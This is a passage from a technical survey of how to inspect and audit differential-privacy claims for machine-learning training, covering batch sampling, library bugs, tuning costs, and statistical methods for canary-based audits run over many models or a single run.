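Their worst case is a dataset in which every gradient is −1 except the target's, which is +1, or 0 if the record is blanked. All batches have the same size, so before noise is added, every batch without the target has the same sum. The sum of the batch with the target is 2 higher if the target is present and 1 higher if it is blank. For a batch without the target to end up more than 4.25 above the shared sum, the noise must exceed 8.5 standard deviations, which practically never happens, even among 10,000 batches. The probability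 that any batch ends up that high is therefore 3.4 in a million if the target is present and 4 in 100 billion if it is blank. An epsilon of 1.96 would allow the probability with the target present to be barely more than one in a million.

Shuffling fails to hide the target here because the target's batch stands out even when the record is blank. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary and a blank record leaves no gap, so the attacker has to search all 10,000 batches.

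Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private image classifiers and language models. One paper stated that it shuffled, and the code of the other did so by default. About two-thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than Poisson accounting allows. These are the largest gaps for some of the datasets, at a delta of 10⁻⁵:

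| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Epsilon from Poisson accounting | Lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The gaps are larger for text, probably because the language models used less noise per step. The calculation does not depend on the kind of data.

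These figures assume an attacker who controls every gradient in the dataset. Annamalai and colleagues also trained real image models with a claimed epsilon of 1.0. With batches of 100, an attacker who controlled the target's gradient and one other in each batch obtained a lower bound on epsilon of 3.46, which violates the claim. With batches of 1,000, the bound was 0.96, which does not. An attacker who controlled only the target's gradient never obtained a bound above the claimed epsilon. The published epsilons are therefore false as guarantees, but these results are little evidence that an ordinary attacker could exploit the gap between the claimed and actual epsilon.

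An inspector who finds that the run shuffled its data can still calculate a safe bound by assuming that random batching adds no privacy. Each record is used once per pass, so E passes give a mu of √E/σ. Ten passes over the film reviews give a mu of 4.0 and an epsilon of about 24. The true epsilon is between 9.8 and 24, rather than the 3.0 from Poisson accounting.

Some programs shuffle only partially. If a dataset doesn't fit in memory, for example, the program may shuffle only within a small buffer. On 10,000 shopping records with a claimed epsilon of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of at least 0.29 when the program used a buffer of 1,000 records, and at least 1.00 when it formed the batches first and then shuffled their order. They found 290 files on GitHub that batch before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first, mostly in projects without differential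 privacy.

### Truncated Poisson sampling

Developers avoid Poisson sampling because its batches vary in size, which slows down hardware built for fixed sizes. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, solve this by setting a maximum size. The program fills smaller batches with dummy records that have no effect and randomly drops records from larger ones. Dropping records departs slightly from the proof, which adds at most this much to delta:

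T × (1 + e^ε) × P(a batch exceeds the maximum)

VaultGemma uses this method, and its published settings suggest that doing so increases delta only slightly. It trained on 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time in 64 rounds, so a batch could hold 524,288 sequences. The expected batch size was 517,989, with a standard deviation of about 720, so the maximum was almost nine standard deviations above the expected size. The formula gives an extra delta of about 10⁻¹², or 1% of the stated delta.

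Chua and colleagues tested the method on about 46 million online advertising records. With the same noise, it was about as accurate as shuffling. At an epsilon of 5, it was more accurate than shuffling with correct privacy accounting, which requires more noise. Shuffling did slightly better only at high epsilons.

The logs can show whether a program used Poisson sampling or shuffling. With Poisson sampling, VaultGemma's batch sizes before padding should vary by several hundred sequences from step to step, and about 1.7% of its sequences should never have entered a batch. Constant batch sizes before padding, or records that all appear equally often, suggest shuffling.

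### Steps, random numbers and rounding

The number of steps in the accounting has to match the log, including any steps the developer added because the model was still improving. With Poisson sampling, 20% more steps raise mu by very roughly 10%. Restarts after a crash also need checking, because if the program resets its random number generator, later steps may reuse earlier noise. An attacker who sees two updates with the same noise can remove it by subtracting one from the other.

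Rounding can also break the privacy guarantee. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to two different sums can give two slightly different sets of possible results. If a result is possible with only one dataset, an attacker who sees it knows for certain which dataset was used, whatever epsilon the accountant calculates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) warns that automated tools for checking privacy code tend to treat the basic noise routines as correct, so they can miss this flaw. Carefully generated whole-number noise, the kind the Census Bureau used, avoids it.

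### Preprocessing and bugs in current libraries

Other preprocessing based on private data needs its own share of epsilon, just as tokenizers and vocabularies do. For images, this includes the average brightness used to rescale them. For tables, it includes the list of categories and the range of each column. A category list can be especially revealing, because a rare diagnosis in a hospital's list means that at least one patient has it.

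Cebere and colleagues built a tool that finds such leaks. It runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and makes every noise step return the same output both times. Any remaining difference outside the noise steps must come from the private record. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ by more than the program declares. In 12 open-source libraries it found 13 privacy violations, including these:

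| Library | Error |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then calculates from the original data anyway |
| Diffprivlib | Reads the list of possible classes from the private data |
| dpmm | Takes the range of each column from the private data |
| MOSTLY AI | Spends epsilon twice on some columns but counts it once |
| Synthcity | Can set the noise to zero |

All five examples involve tables, where programs do a lot of preprocessing before adding noise. An inspector of a tabular model should therefore spend more time on that step, while batch sampling matters more for a large text model.

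The tool found no violations in Google's JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy libraries. Cebere and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the libraries correct, because the tool tests only particular datasets and paths through the code. They also stopped at the first bug in each program, so the programs that failed may contain more. Missing values caused problems in many libraries. A comparison such as "is this larger than C?" returns false for a missing number, so the number can get past the clipping step.

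*JAX-Privacy* (2026) argues that the library's design makes audits easier because the code passes data and random noise explicitly from one function to the next instead of changing them inside an object. VaultGemma used the library's clipping and noise components but separate code for batch sampling, so an audit that finds no errors in the library does not cover VaultGemma's sampling code.

### The privacy cost of tuning

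Developers usually train many models to find good settings and publish the epsilon of only the last one. Suppose a developer trains 20 models on private data, each with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, and releases the most accurate. The released model is poor only if all 20 are poor. If one record makes a poor result e times as likely in each run, it makes 20 poor results e²⁰ times as likely, so the released model can have an epsilon of 20.

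Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that settings chosen with non-private runs can leak private information. They also analysed a way to reduce the privacy loss from choosing among private runs, in which the developer draws the number of runs at random and keeps it secret. If the number follows a geometric distribution (the number of tosses of a suitably biased coin until the first head) and delta is zero, the epsilon of the best model is at most three times that of one run. They extended this kind of result to Rényi DP, so developers can use it for DP-SGD. A developer can also count every run towards the privacy loss, which multiplies mu by about 4.5 for 20 equal runs, or tune on public data, which adds no privacy loss.

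Few developers do any of this. Gboard's guarantee explicitly excludes tuning. *VaultGemma* describes seven training runs with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level, but its privacy accounting does not list any privacy loss from them. If those runs used the private text, the epsilon of 2.0 covers only the final run.

Leaving hyperparameter tuning out of the privacy accounting is probably less serious than a mistake in the noise. If a developer picks one of 20 learning rates and then trains a fresh private model with it, the choice conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, too little to reveal a passage of text. It could still reveal that one record was present, so the published epsilon does not bound the privacy loss of the whole process.

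Repeated runs also help show whether a method is as accurate as its developers say, because noise can make a single run look good by luck. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, reproduced the accuracy results of 11 recent methods for private image classification. Only seven fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or models. Some of the others had reported only a single run. However, replicating a method's accuracy doesn't show that the method is private. Backpropagation Clipping also reached 98.9% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues ran it, even though it used far too little noise.

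### Records to request

An inspector should ask for:

- the exact versions of the training code and libraries, with any local changes
- the configuration file and the accountant's full input and output, including delta and the neighbour rule
- the code that forms batches, and a log of batch sizes before padding
- a log of every training step and restart, with the noise level and the handling of random seeds
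- test results showing how far one record can move the clipped sum, with the noise switched off
- a list of everything calculated from private data before training, with the epsilon spent on each item
- a list of all other training runs on the private data, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing the released model

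## Auditing by training many models

An audit tests the training program by running it. It can catch errors that an inspector overlooks, and it is useful to outsiders, who may never see the code. The auditor trains many models, some with one chosen record and some without it, and measures how reliably an attack can tell the two groups apart. If the attack succeeds more often than the claimed epsilon allows, the claim is false, whatever the cause. An audit of this kind refuted Backpropagation Clipping's claimed epsilon of 0.21.

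### The steps of an audit

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, a record whose presence should be easy to detect.
2. Train n models on the dataset alone and n models on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh random noise each time.
3. Give every model a score, such as how well it predicts the canary.
4. Set a threshold, and guess that the canary was present whenever the score is above it.
5. Count the false positives among the models trained without the canary and the false negatives among those trained with it.
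6. Work out how high the true error rates could plausibly be.
7. Convert these limits into a lower bound on epsilon and compare it with the claim.

The sixth step is needed because a limited number of models may produce fewer errors than usual by luck. Auditors mostly use Clopper-Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors. If k of n models produce an error, the upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Two such limits, one for each kind of error, both hold at least 95% of the time.

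Let a be the upper limit on the false positive rate and b the upper limit on the false negative rate. Rearranging the two conditions that every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm must satisfy gives a direct lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ) / a)

The bound also holds with a and b swapped, and the auditor uses whichever version is larger.

### Two bounds from the same 2,000 models

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and fixes the attack's threshold in advance. The attack produces 350 true positives and 20 false positives, so it misses the canary 650 times. The Clopper-Pearson upper limits are 3.07% for the false positive rate and 68% for the false negative rate. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the direct lower bound on epsilon is ln(0.32/0.0307), or about 2.3.

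Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, introduced a method that gets much more from the same counts. It assumes that the algorithm follows a mu-GDP curve and finds the smallest mu that fits the limits:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b)

This gives a mu of 1.87 − 0.47 = 1.40, which the usual conversion turns into an epsilon of about 6.5 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

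The direct method assumes nothing about the algorithm and uses only the fact that the attack returns "yes" at least ten times as often with the canary as without it. For Gaussian noise, a stricter threshold would make this ratio much larger. With a mu of 1.40, only one in 21 million models trained without the canary passes the threshold that determines epsilon, compared with about one in 24,000 trained with it. An auditor with 2,000 models cannot measure such low rates, but can use the mu method to infer them from the shape of the Gaussian curve.

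If the assumed shape is wrong, the epsilon of 6.5 can be wrong too. An algorithm with an epsilon of 2.9 and a delta of zero could have true error rates of exactly 2% and 65%, and the mu method would then give more than twice its true epsilon. The assumption matters less if the developer has claimed a mu. A mu-GDP guarantee has to hold at every threshold, so a lower bound of 1.40 directly contradicts any smaller claimed mu.

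The number of models also limits what the direct method can show. A flawless attack on 1,000 models per side still leaves an upper limit of 0.37% on each error rate, so the lower bound on epsilon cannot exceed ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) used this many models, 2,000 in total, so it could not have refuted a claimed epsilon of 8 even if the program had added no noise. Refuting it would take a flawless attack on about 11,000 models per side. Some auditors want 99.999% confidence for critical uses, which lowers the maximum bound for 2,000 models to 4.4.

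With the mu method, the ceiling for 2,000 models is about 36. When Nasr, Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on Gaussian noise, the direct method needed 100 million observations to come close to the true epsilon, while the mu method needed 1,000.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

In many published audits, the auditor calculates the bound at every possible threshold and publishes the highest, rather than fixing one threshold in advance. Dorseuil and colleagues showed in October 2026 that the resulting bounds do not have the stated confidence. At any single threshold, the limits fail at most 5% of the time, but choosing the highest bound favours thresholds where chance has inflated it.

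Simulated audits of a Gaussian mechanism with a known mu show the size of the effect. Each setting was audited 10,000 times. With a mu of 2 and 10,000 scores on each side, the highest bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits, almost four times the promised 5%. The problem grew with more data: the worst rate was below 5% with 100 scores per side and 9% with 1,000. A regulator who audited correct programs this way could wrongly accuse up to one in five of them.

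Dorseuil and colleagues compare four ways to choose a threshold from the data without losing the stated confidence:

- **Holdout.** The auditor picks the threshold with some of the models and calculates the bound with the others. Luck in the first group cannot inflate the result in the second, but fewer models remain for the bound.
- **Bonferroni correction.** The auditor lists m thresholds before seeing any scores and makes each limit stricter, dividing its permitted chance of failure by m. All the limits then hold together with the original confidence, so the auditor can use whichever threshold gives the best bound.
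- **DKW inequality.** This result, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, limits how far observed rates can be from the true ones at all thresholds at once. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor adds √(ln(40)/(2n)) to each error rate.
- **K-fold selection.** The auditor splits the scores into K parts, picks a threshold on one part and calculates a bound on the rest, then repeats this for each part. The highest of the K bounds is valid if each one has only a Kth of the permitted chance of failure.

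The cost of each correction is easy to see in the example with 2,000 models. Suppose every method leads to a threshold with the same observed error rates, 2% and 65%:

| Method | Limit on false positives | Limit on false negatives | Direct bound on epsilon | Bound through mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 3.1% | 68% | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Holdout, half the models | 3.6% | 69% | 2.1 | 5.9 |
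| K-fold, five parts | 3.7% | 69% | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 3.7% | 69% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| DKW | 6.3% | 69% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

DKW does badly here because it adds 4.3 percentage points to every rate, which triples a false positive rate of 2%. It does better at thresholds where both error rates are moderate. When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated real audits, no method was always best, but K-fold always ranked first or second among the valid methods. They suggest it as a default and warn auditors to choose the method before seeing the scores, since picking the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

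All four corrections are stricter than they need to be. In the simulations, they failed in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 95% confidence allows up to 5%. A corrected audit therefore raises few false alarms but can miss a small violation that a less strict method would catch.

### What the auditor can see and control

An audit result also depends on how much power the auditor has. The auditor may see:

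- the final model's answers, like a customer who uses it online
- the final weights, like anyone who downloads an open model
- the weights or noisy gradients at every step, like the server in federated learning

The auditor may also control part of the training:

- one training example, which may be an ordinary record or one designed to stand out
- a gradient inserted directly into the training steps, which need not come from any real example
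- the initial weights, like a company that publishes a pretrained model for others to fine-tune
- the whole dataset, including an unrealistic one chosen to make the canary as visible as possible

DP-SGD's proof covers an attacker with all these powers, so an audit may use any of them to refute a claim. Results from audits that use less power are more informative about realistic attackers. Researchers often call weaker access "black-box" and stronger access "white-box", but they don't always mean the same thing by these terms. For example, some audits described as black-box let the auditor choose the initial weights.

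### How measured epsilon approached the claims

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited DP-SGD with data poisoning, adding an example designed to change the model. Ordinary poisoning attacks push a model in directions where the data already vary a lot, so the noise and the other examples can hide their effect. Their new attack, ClipBKD, builds its poisoned example along the direction where the data vary least. On their conference poster, they put the existing gap between proofs and attacks at more than a hundredfold, and reported narrowing it to five- to tenfold in some cases. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* later tried a different poisoning attack on DP-SGD and found it about as effective as ClipBKD.

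Dorseuil and colleagues reran the ClipBKD audit on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For a claimed epsilon of 8, the original method gave a lower bound of only 0.94. This is weak evidence that the model was safer than claimed, because even a flawless attack would have given only about 1.14 under the audit's settings. The audit inserted the canary four times and divided the measured epsilon by four, because differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for groups of records. It also used half the models to choose the threshold, which left 500 per side, and required 99% confidence.

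In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested how much each power helps an attacker. Their first attacker sees only a model's answers and tries to tell whether an ordinary image was in the training data. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a claimed epsilon of 4. This gave a lower bound of 0.31 on epsilon. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the attack did no better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike that adding one hardly changes the model.

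These results could mean that DP-SGD protects data better than its proof guarantees, or that the attack was weak. Tests with more powerful attackers showed the second. Using a specially designed image revealed more leakage than using an ordinary one. Letting the attacker see every intermediate model, instead of only the final one, helped surprisingly little. When the attacker could also insert gradients and choose the whole dataset, the lower bound on epsilon for MNIST matched the claimed value of 2.

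Until then, better proofs had repeatedly lowered the epsilon of the same algorithm. Once an attack matches the proven epsilon, only a proof that assumes a weaker attacker can lower it further. However, the dataset in this attack contained only the canary, so training on it could not produce a useful model.

The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues came close to the claimed epsilon on ordinary datasets. They inserted a canary gradient with the value C, the clipping threshold, in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. At each step, the auditor multiplied the noisy gradient by the canary and added up the results to get a score. The other examples contributed almost nothing to that coordinate, so after rescaling, the score came from a normal distribution centred on 0 without the canary and 1 with it. Deciding which distribution produced the score is the same guessing game that defines mu.

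Each training step gives the auditor one score with the canary and one without, so two training runs provide thousands of scores. The auditor then calculates the privacy loss for the whole run from the privacy loss per step. This method saves a lot of computing but relies on the composition theorem, and Nasr and colleagues note that the method would probably miss an error in how the program samples batches.

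Most attackers see only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues gave the auditor only the finished model and one chosen image, and obtained a lower bound on epsilon of about 1.6 from 2,000 CIFAR-10 models with a claimed epsilon of 8. The same attack gave lower bounds between 23 and 41 on models trained with clipping but no noise. This shows that the attack could detect much larger privacy losses and that clipping alone provided practically no privacy.

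In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) narrowed this gap by choosing the initial weights. They first trained a model without privacy on similar data, so it already predicted ordinary images well. Those images produced small gradients in private training, which made the gradient of a blank canary image stand out. On MNIST, five passes of this pretraining halved the average gradient. For a claimed epsilon of 10, the measured value rose from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. For a claimed epsilon of 1, the measured value stayed below 0.1 on both, partly because each audit used only 200 models.

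Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured an epsilon still closer to the claimed value when private training changed only the last layer of a pretrained model. Their detailed results give 9.33 for a claimed epsilon of 10, although their introduction gives 8.30. In some of these tests, the highest result from five audits exceeded the claim, with 1.37 for a claimed 1 and 4.28 for a claimed 4. They attributed this to random variation rather than a privacy violation. They had chosen the threshold using the same scores from which they estimated epsilon, which makes such false alarms more likely.

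In work published in 2025, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot gave the auditor only the initial and final weights but allowed inserted gradients. In the version that Dorseuil and colleagues reran, the canary gradient enters at every step, always in the same coordinate. Leaving aside the learning rate, T steps shift that coordinate by T × C. The noise grows only to √T × σC, because independent noise partly cancels. The ratio of the two gives

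μ = √T / σ

This is also the total mu for an attacker who sees all T steps, so hiding the intermediate weights does not help against such a canary.

Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the bounds from all these methods except the 2021 one, which does not clearly state how it chose its threshold. They used new training runs and averaged the results over 16 repetitions:

| Audit | Data | Claimed epsilon | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound |
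|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | Housing data | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The ClipBKD audit had used a valid holdout method, so a better correction raised its bounds. The best valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower for the audits that had picked the best threshold on the same scores they used to compute their bounds, including two that train only one model. The largest relative drops came at a claimed epsilon of 1, the level that offers the most meaningful protection.

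Each drop reflects both the bias and the caution built into the corrections. The attacks remain useful, and the old figures are still reasonable estimates of leakage. But for claimed epsilons of 4 or more, the 2023 method now demonstrates only 46% to 75% of the claimed value, down from 78% to 88%, which leaves more room for a faulty program to pass the audit.

### Auditing Rényi DP

Many accountants work in Rényi DP. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audit the Rényi divergence directly instead of converting from error rates at a threshold. They collect the errors on the canary from 500 models trained with it and 500 trained without it. A small neural network, the critic, then looks for a function g of these errors that makes the following expression as large as possible:

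t/(t − 1) · ln E₁[e^((t − 1)g)] − ln E₀[e^(tg)]

Here t is the order of the Rényi divergence, E₁ is the average over one group of models and E₀ is the average over the other. With exact averages, the expression never exceeds the true divergence, whatever function is used, and equals it for the best possible function. The auditor calculates the expression in both directions and keeps the larger result.

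Their main theorem concerns the error from using a limited number of models. For a critic with d adjustable parameters and n models per side, the error is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many models. They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better in general at estimating this expression for all critics of such a class. The guarantees are "optimal" in this sense, which does not mean that the attack finds all the leakage.

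In the experiments, they chose the initial weights in the same way as Annamalai and De Cristofaro. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at order 2:

| Claimed Rényi divergence | Earlier method, converted | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

The new method's estimates are closer to the claimed divergence than the older method's when the claim is low, by a wide margin, but further from it when the claim is high. At a claimed divergence of 10, about half of the average that determines the true value comes from outcomes that fewer than one model in 1,000 produces, so a sample of 500 will usually contain none of them. At order 1.25, which gives less weight to rare outcomes, the new method's estimates were higher than the older method's at every level.

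The new estimates do not appear to include an allowance for chance. Kim and colleagues prove a lower confidence bound for a related estimator, which subtracts ln(1/β)/(t − 1) from the estimate, where t is the order and β is the permitted probability that the bound fails. At 95% confidence, this subtracts 12 at order 1.25 and 3.0 at order 2, where every estimate is below 3.0. Their sharper interval for the critic contains a constant that the theorem gives only approximately and that can grow exponentially with the range of the critic's values. The method is a promising way to estimate leakage, but these figures could not support a finding that a developer broke a Rényi DP claim.

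### Whether tight results carry over to other data

*A General Framework* suggested that leakage depends on the dataset. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 with inserted gradients on photographs, shopping records (Purchase) and images of random pixels. For the photographs they used two kinds of network, a Wide ResNet and a simpler ConvNet. These are their measured values, with thresholds chosen on the same scores:

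| Data and network | Claimed epsilon 1 | Claimed epsilon 4 | Claimed epsilon 8 | Claimed epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.75 | 3.40 | 5.80 | 11.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.77 | 3.34 | 6.12 | 12.08 |
| Purchase | 0.78 | 3.54 | 6.40 | 12.42 |
| Random pixels, Wide ResNet | 0.74 | 3.14 | 7.14 | 13.14 |

The results carried over well, as one would expect, because an inserted gradient always has the full length C and hardly overlaps with the others, so the content of the data barely matters. The same test should work on a language model or a table of hospital records, although these studies tried neither.

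When the canary had to be a real training example, Nasr and colleagues used their access to every training step to design images whose gradients overlapped as little as possible with the average gradient. The bounds were almost tight for Wide ResNets on every dataset they tried, but much looser for the ConvNet on CIFAR-10.

When the auditor saw only the final model, the lower bound depended on both the data and the network. The bound of 1.6 came from a Wide ResNet that classified more than 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The ConvNet and the model of shopping records were less than 50% accurate, and their bounds were much lower. The random images gave no useful bound. A model that has learned little may contain little information about the canary, so a low measured epsilon on one kind of data does not predict a low one on another.

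Using a smaller dataset can also raise the measured epsilon. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro used 1,000 images instead of 25,000, the measured epsilon on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.96 to 6.95, with the claimed epsilon fixed at 10. On MNIST it rose from 6.48 to 7.21. Testing a program on a small sample may therefore reveal violations that an audit of the full training run would miss.

This evidence is weakest for random batches. Most of the tight audits put the canary in every step, which tests the clipping and the noise but not the sampling. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the whole dataset as a single batch, and they note that their audit with hidden intermediate weights left a significant gap when training used random batches. In a review of 45 auditing papers selected in January 2025, Annamalai and colleagues found only one audit of DP-SGD that was tight without modifying the training program,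 and it covered only simple logistic regression models. For a model such as VaultGemma, an audit of the noise alone leaves out the sampling, which provides most of the protection reflected in its epsilon.

These audits require too much computation for large models. The first experiment by Nasr, Song and colleagues took 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, and training VaultGemma 2,000 times would be impractical. A developer can run the same program on a smaller model, which would reveal a wrong noise scale or a clipping error, but not an error that appears only at full size, for example when thousands of chips each add part of the noise. Testing the full run requires a method that works with a single model.

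## Auditing a model that is trained only once

A developer who can train a model only once can still audit it by planting many canaries instead of one. Each canary provides one observation, as a whole model did in the audits above. Researchers tried this before anyone had shown it was valid. The guesses about the canaries all come from the same model, so they are not independent, and treating the canaries as a group would multiply epsilon by the number of canaries.

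In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proved that an auditor can avoid this penalty by choosing at random which canaries to include.

### The coin-flip method

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Add the ones that land heads to the ordinary training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's error on it.
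4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, and find the largest epsilon under which so many would be very unlikely.

The auditor starts with even odds for each canary, so if delta is zero, the odds rule gives

chance that a guess is correct ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 98.2% at an epsilon of 4. It holds even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed, so r guesses can do no better than r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

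Suppose a developer claims an epsilon of 1 and the auditor makes 1,000 guesses. If the claim is true, the auditor will get at most 731 right on average, and 755 or more right less than 5% of the time. An auditor who gets 800 right can therefore reject the claim. When delta is positive, the theorem adds an allowance that grows with the number of canaries multiplied by delta.

### A worked example

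Steinke and colleagues illustrate the limits of their method with a simple algorithm. For each of 100,000 canaries, the algorithm publishes +1 if the canary is included or −1 if not, plus normal noise with a variance of 4. The average outputs for included and excluded canaries are 2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so mu is 1 and the true epsilon is 4.38 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

The auditor guesses "included" for the 755 highest numbers and "left out" for the 755 lowest. Of these 1,510 guesses, 1,439 are correct. The bound loses ground at each step of the calculation:

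| Step | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| True value | 4.38 |
| Implied by the share of correct guesses, ln(1,439/71) | 3.0 |
| After allowing for luck | 2.8 |
| After allowing for delta | 2.675 |

The largest loss occurs because the count, like the direct method for many models, misses the rare and revealing outcomes that determine epsilon at such a small delta. An algorithm that reports each coin flip, but gives the wrong result with a fixed probability, has no such outcomes, so the method works well on it. With a true epsilon of 4 and 10,000 guesses, the bound is 3.87.

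Delta matters more than its size suggests because the theorem has to cover algorithms that usually behave well but occasionally expose many canaries at once. In the example, this possibility accounts for more than nine-tenths of the permitted 5% chance of error. Gaussian noise does not behave this way, but the method cannot rule out such behavior because it makes no assumption about the noise.

### Results on an image classifier

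Steinke and colleagues then audited DP-SGD on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 5,000 inserted gradients as canaries and observing every training step. For claimed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at an epsilon of 8. However, they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which introduces the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues later measured.

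The results were much weaker when the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model. Using few canaries gave too little evidence, but using many made the model less able to memorise each one. Adding ordinary training images also loosened the bound considerably, perhaps because they really hid the canaries, or perhaps because the attack was too weak to find them.

### How canaries interfere with each other

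Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show that even the best possible guesser can miss enormous privacy violations. They give three algorithms that provide no differential privacy at all:

- One publishes a single randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about that record but has to guess blindly about the others.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. In a single run, the auditor will probably see nothing. The expected share of correct guesses is 1/2 + p/2.
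- The third publishes only whether the number of ones among its input bits is odd or even. Someone who knows every bit but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single bit.

An auditor with unlimited runs could detect all three violations. The third example, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, is the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run, because DP-SGD adds the gradients of many records together.

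The audit measures how well an attacker can guess without knowing which other canaries are present, but the guarantee has to cover an attacker who does know. Suppose 101 canaries are each included by a coin flip, each included canary shifts the same coordinate of the gradient sum by C, and the noise has a standard deviation of C. An attacker who knows which of the other 100 are present can subtract them and faces a mu of 1. For an attacker who doesn't know, the other 100 coin flips add random variation with a standard deviation of 5C, which reduces mu to about 0.2.

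Steinke and colleagues avoided interference by giving each inserted gradient its own coordinate, but real images and sentences cannot be separated as cleanly. If delta is zero, the guesser can also safely learn how each coin landed after guessing it, because the limit on correct guesses already accounts for this knowledge. Keinan and colleagues propose an adaptive version of the audit to reduce interference.

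*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares an audit to sending messages through a noisy channel. Each coin flip is one bit, training is the channel, and the guesses are the received message. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, the channel corrupts at least 27% of the bits, so each canary can transmit at most 0.16 bits.

An auditor cannot always gain unlimited confidence by adding more canaries. The odd-or-even algorithm, for example, outputs a single bit, which cannot carry the results of 1,000 coin flips. More canaries reduce the effect of luck on the result, but if they share an output that can carry only limited information, each one becomes harder to detect.

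### Getting more from the same run

Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri improved the bound by testing a whole trade-off curve instead of one pair of epsilon and delta. This rules out some of the strange algorithms that the original theorem allows for, but the bound is still not tight for Gaussian noise.

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, found another source of loss: the original method treats all guesses alike. An auditor who guesses only about the most extreme scores should be right unusually often, even if the algorithm is fairly private. For example, a single guess about the most extreme of 10¹⁰⁰ scores should almost certainly be correct.

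Their method calculates how many errors a claimed trade-off curve would allow among the r most confident of n guesses, and checks whether the auditor made improbably few. In the worked example, a mu of about 0.94 would produce 86 errors on average, and 71 or fewer only 5% of the time, so the auditor can conclude that mu is at least 0.94. If the curve is Gaussian, the same 1,439 correct guesses therefore give an epsilon of about 4.1, close to the true 4.38.

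The method also avoids the allowance that grows with the number of canaries times delta. In a test with a delta of 0.01, the original method gave no useful bound with more than 100 canaries, while the new method's bound stayed tight. But the tight results come from simulated algorithms that treat each canary separately. On DP-SGD, the new method beat both earlier ones, though Xiang and colleagues note that no method can produce a tight bound when the guesses are poor.

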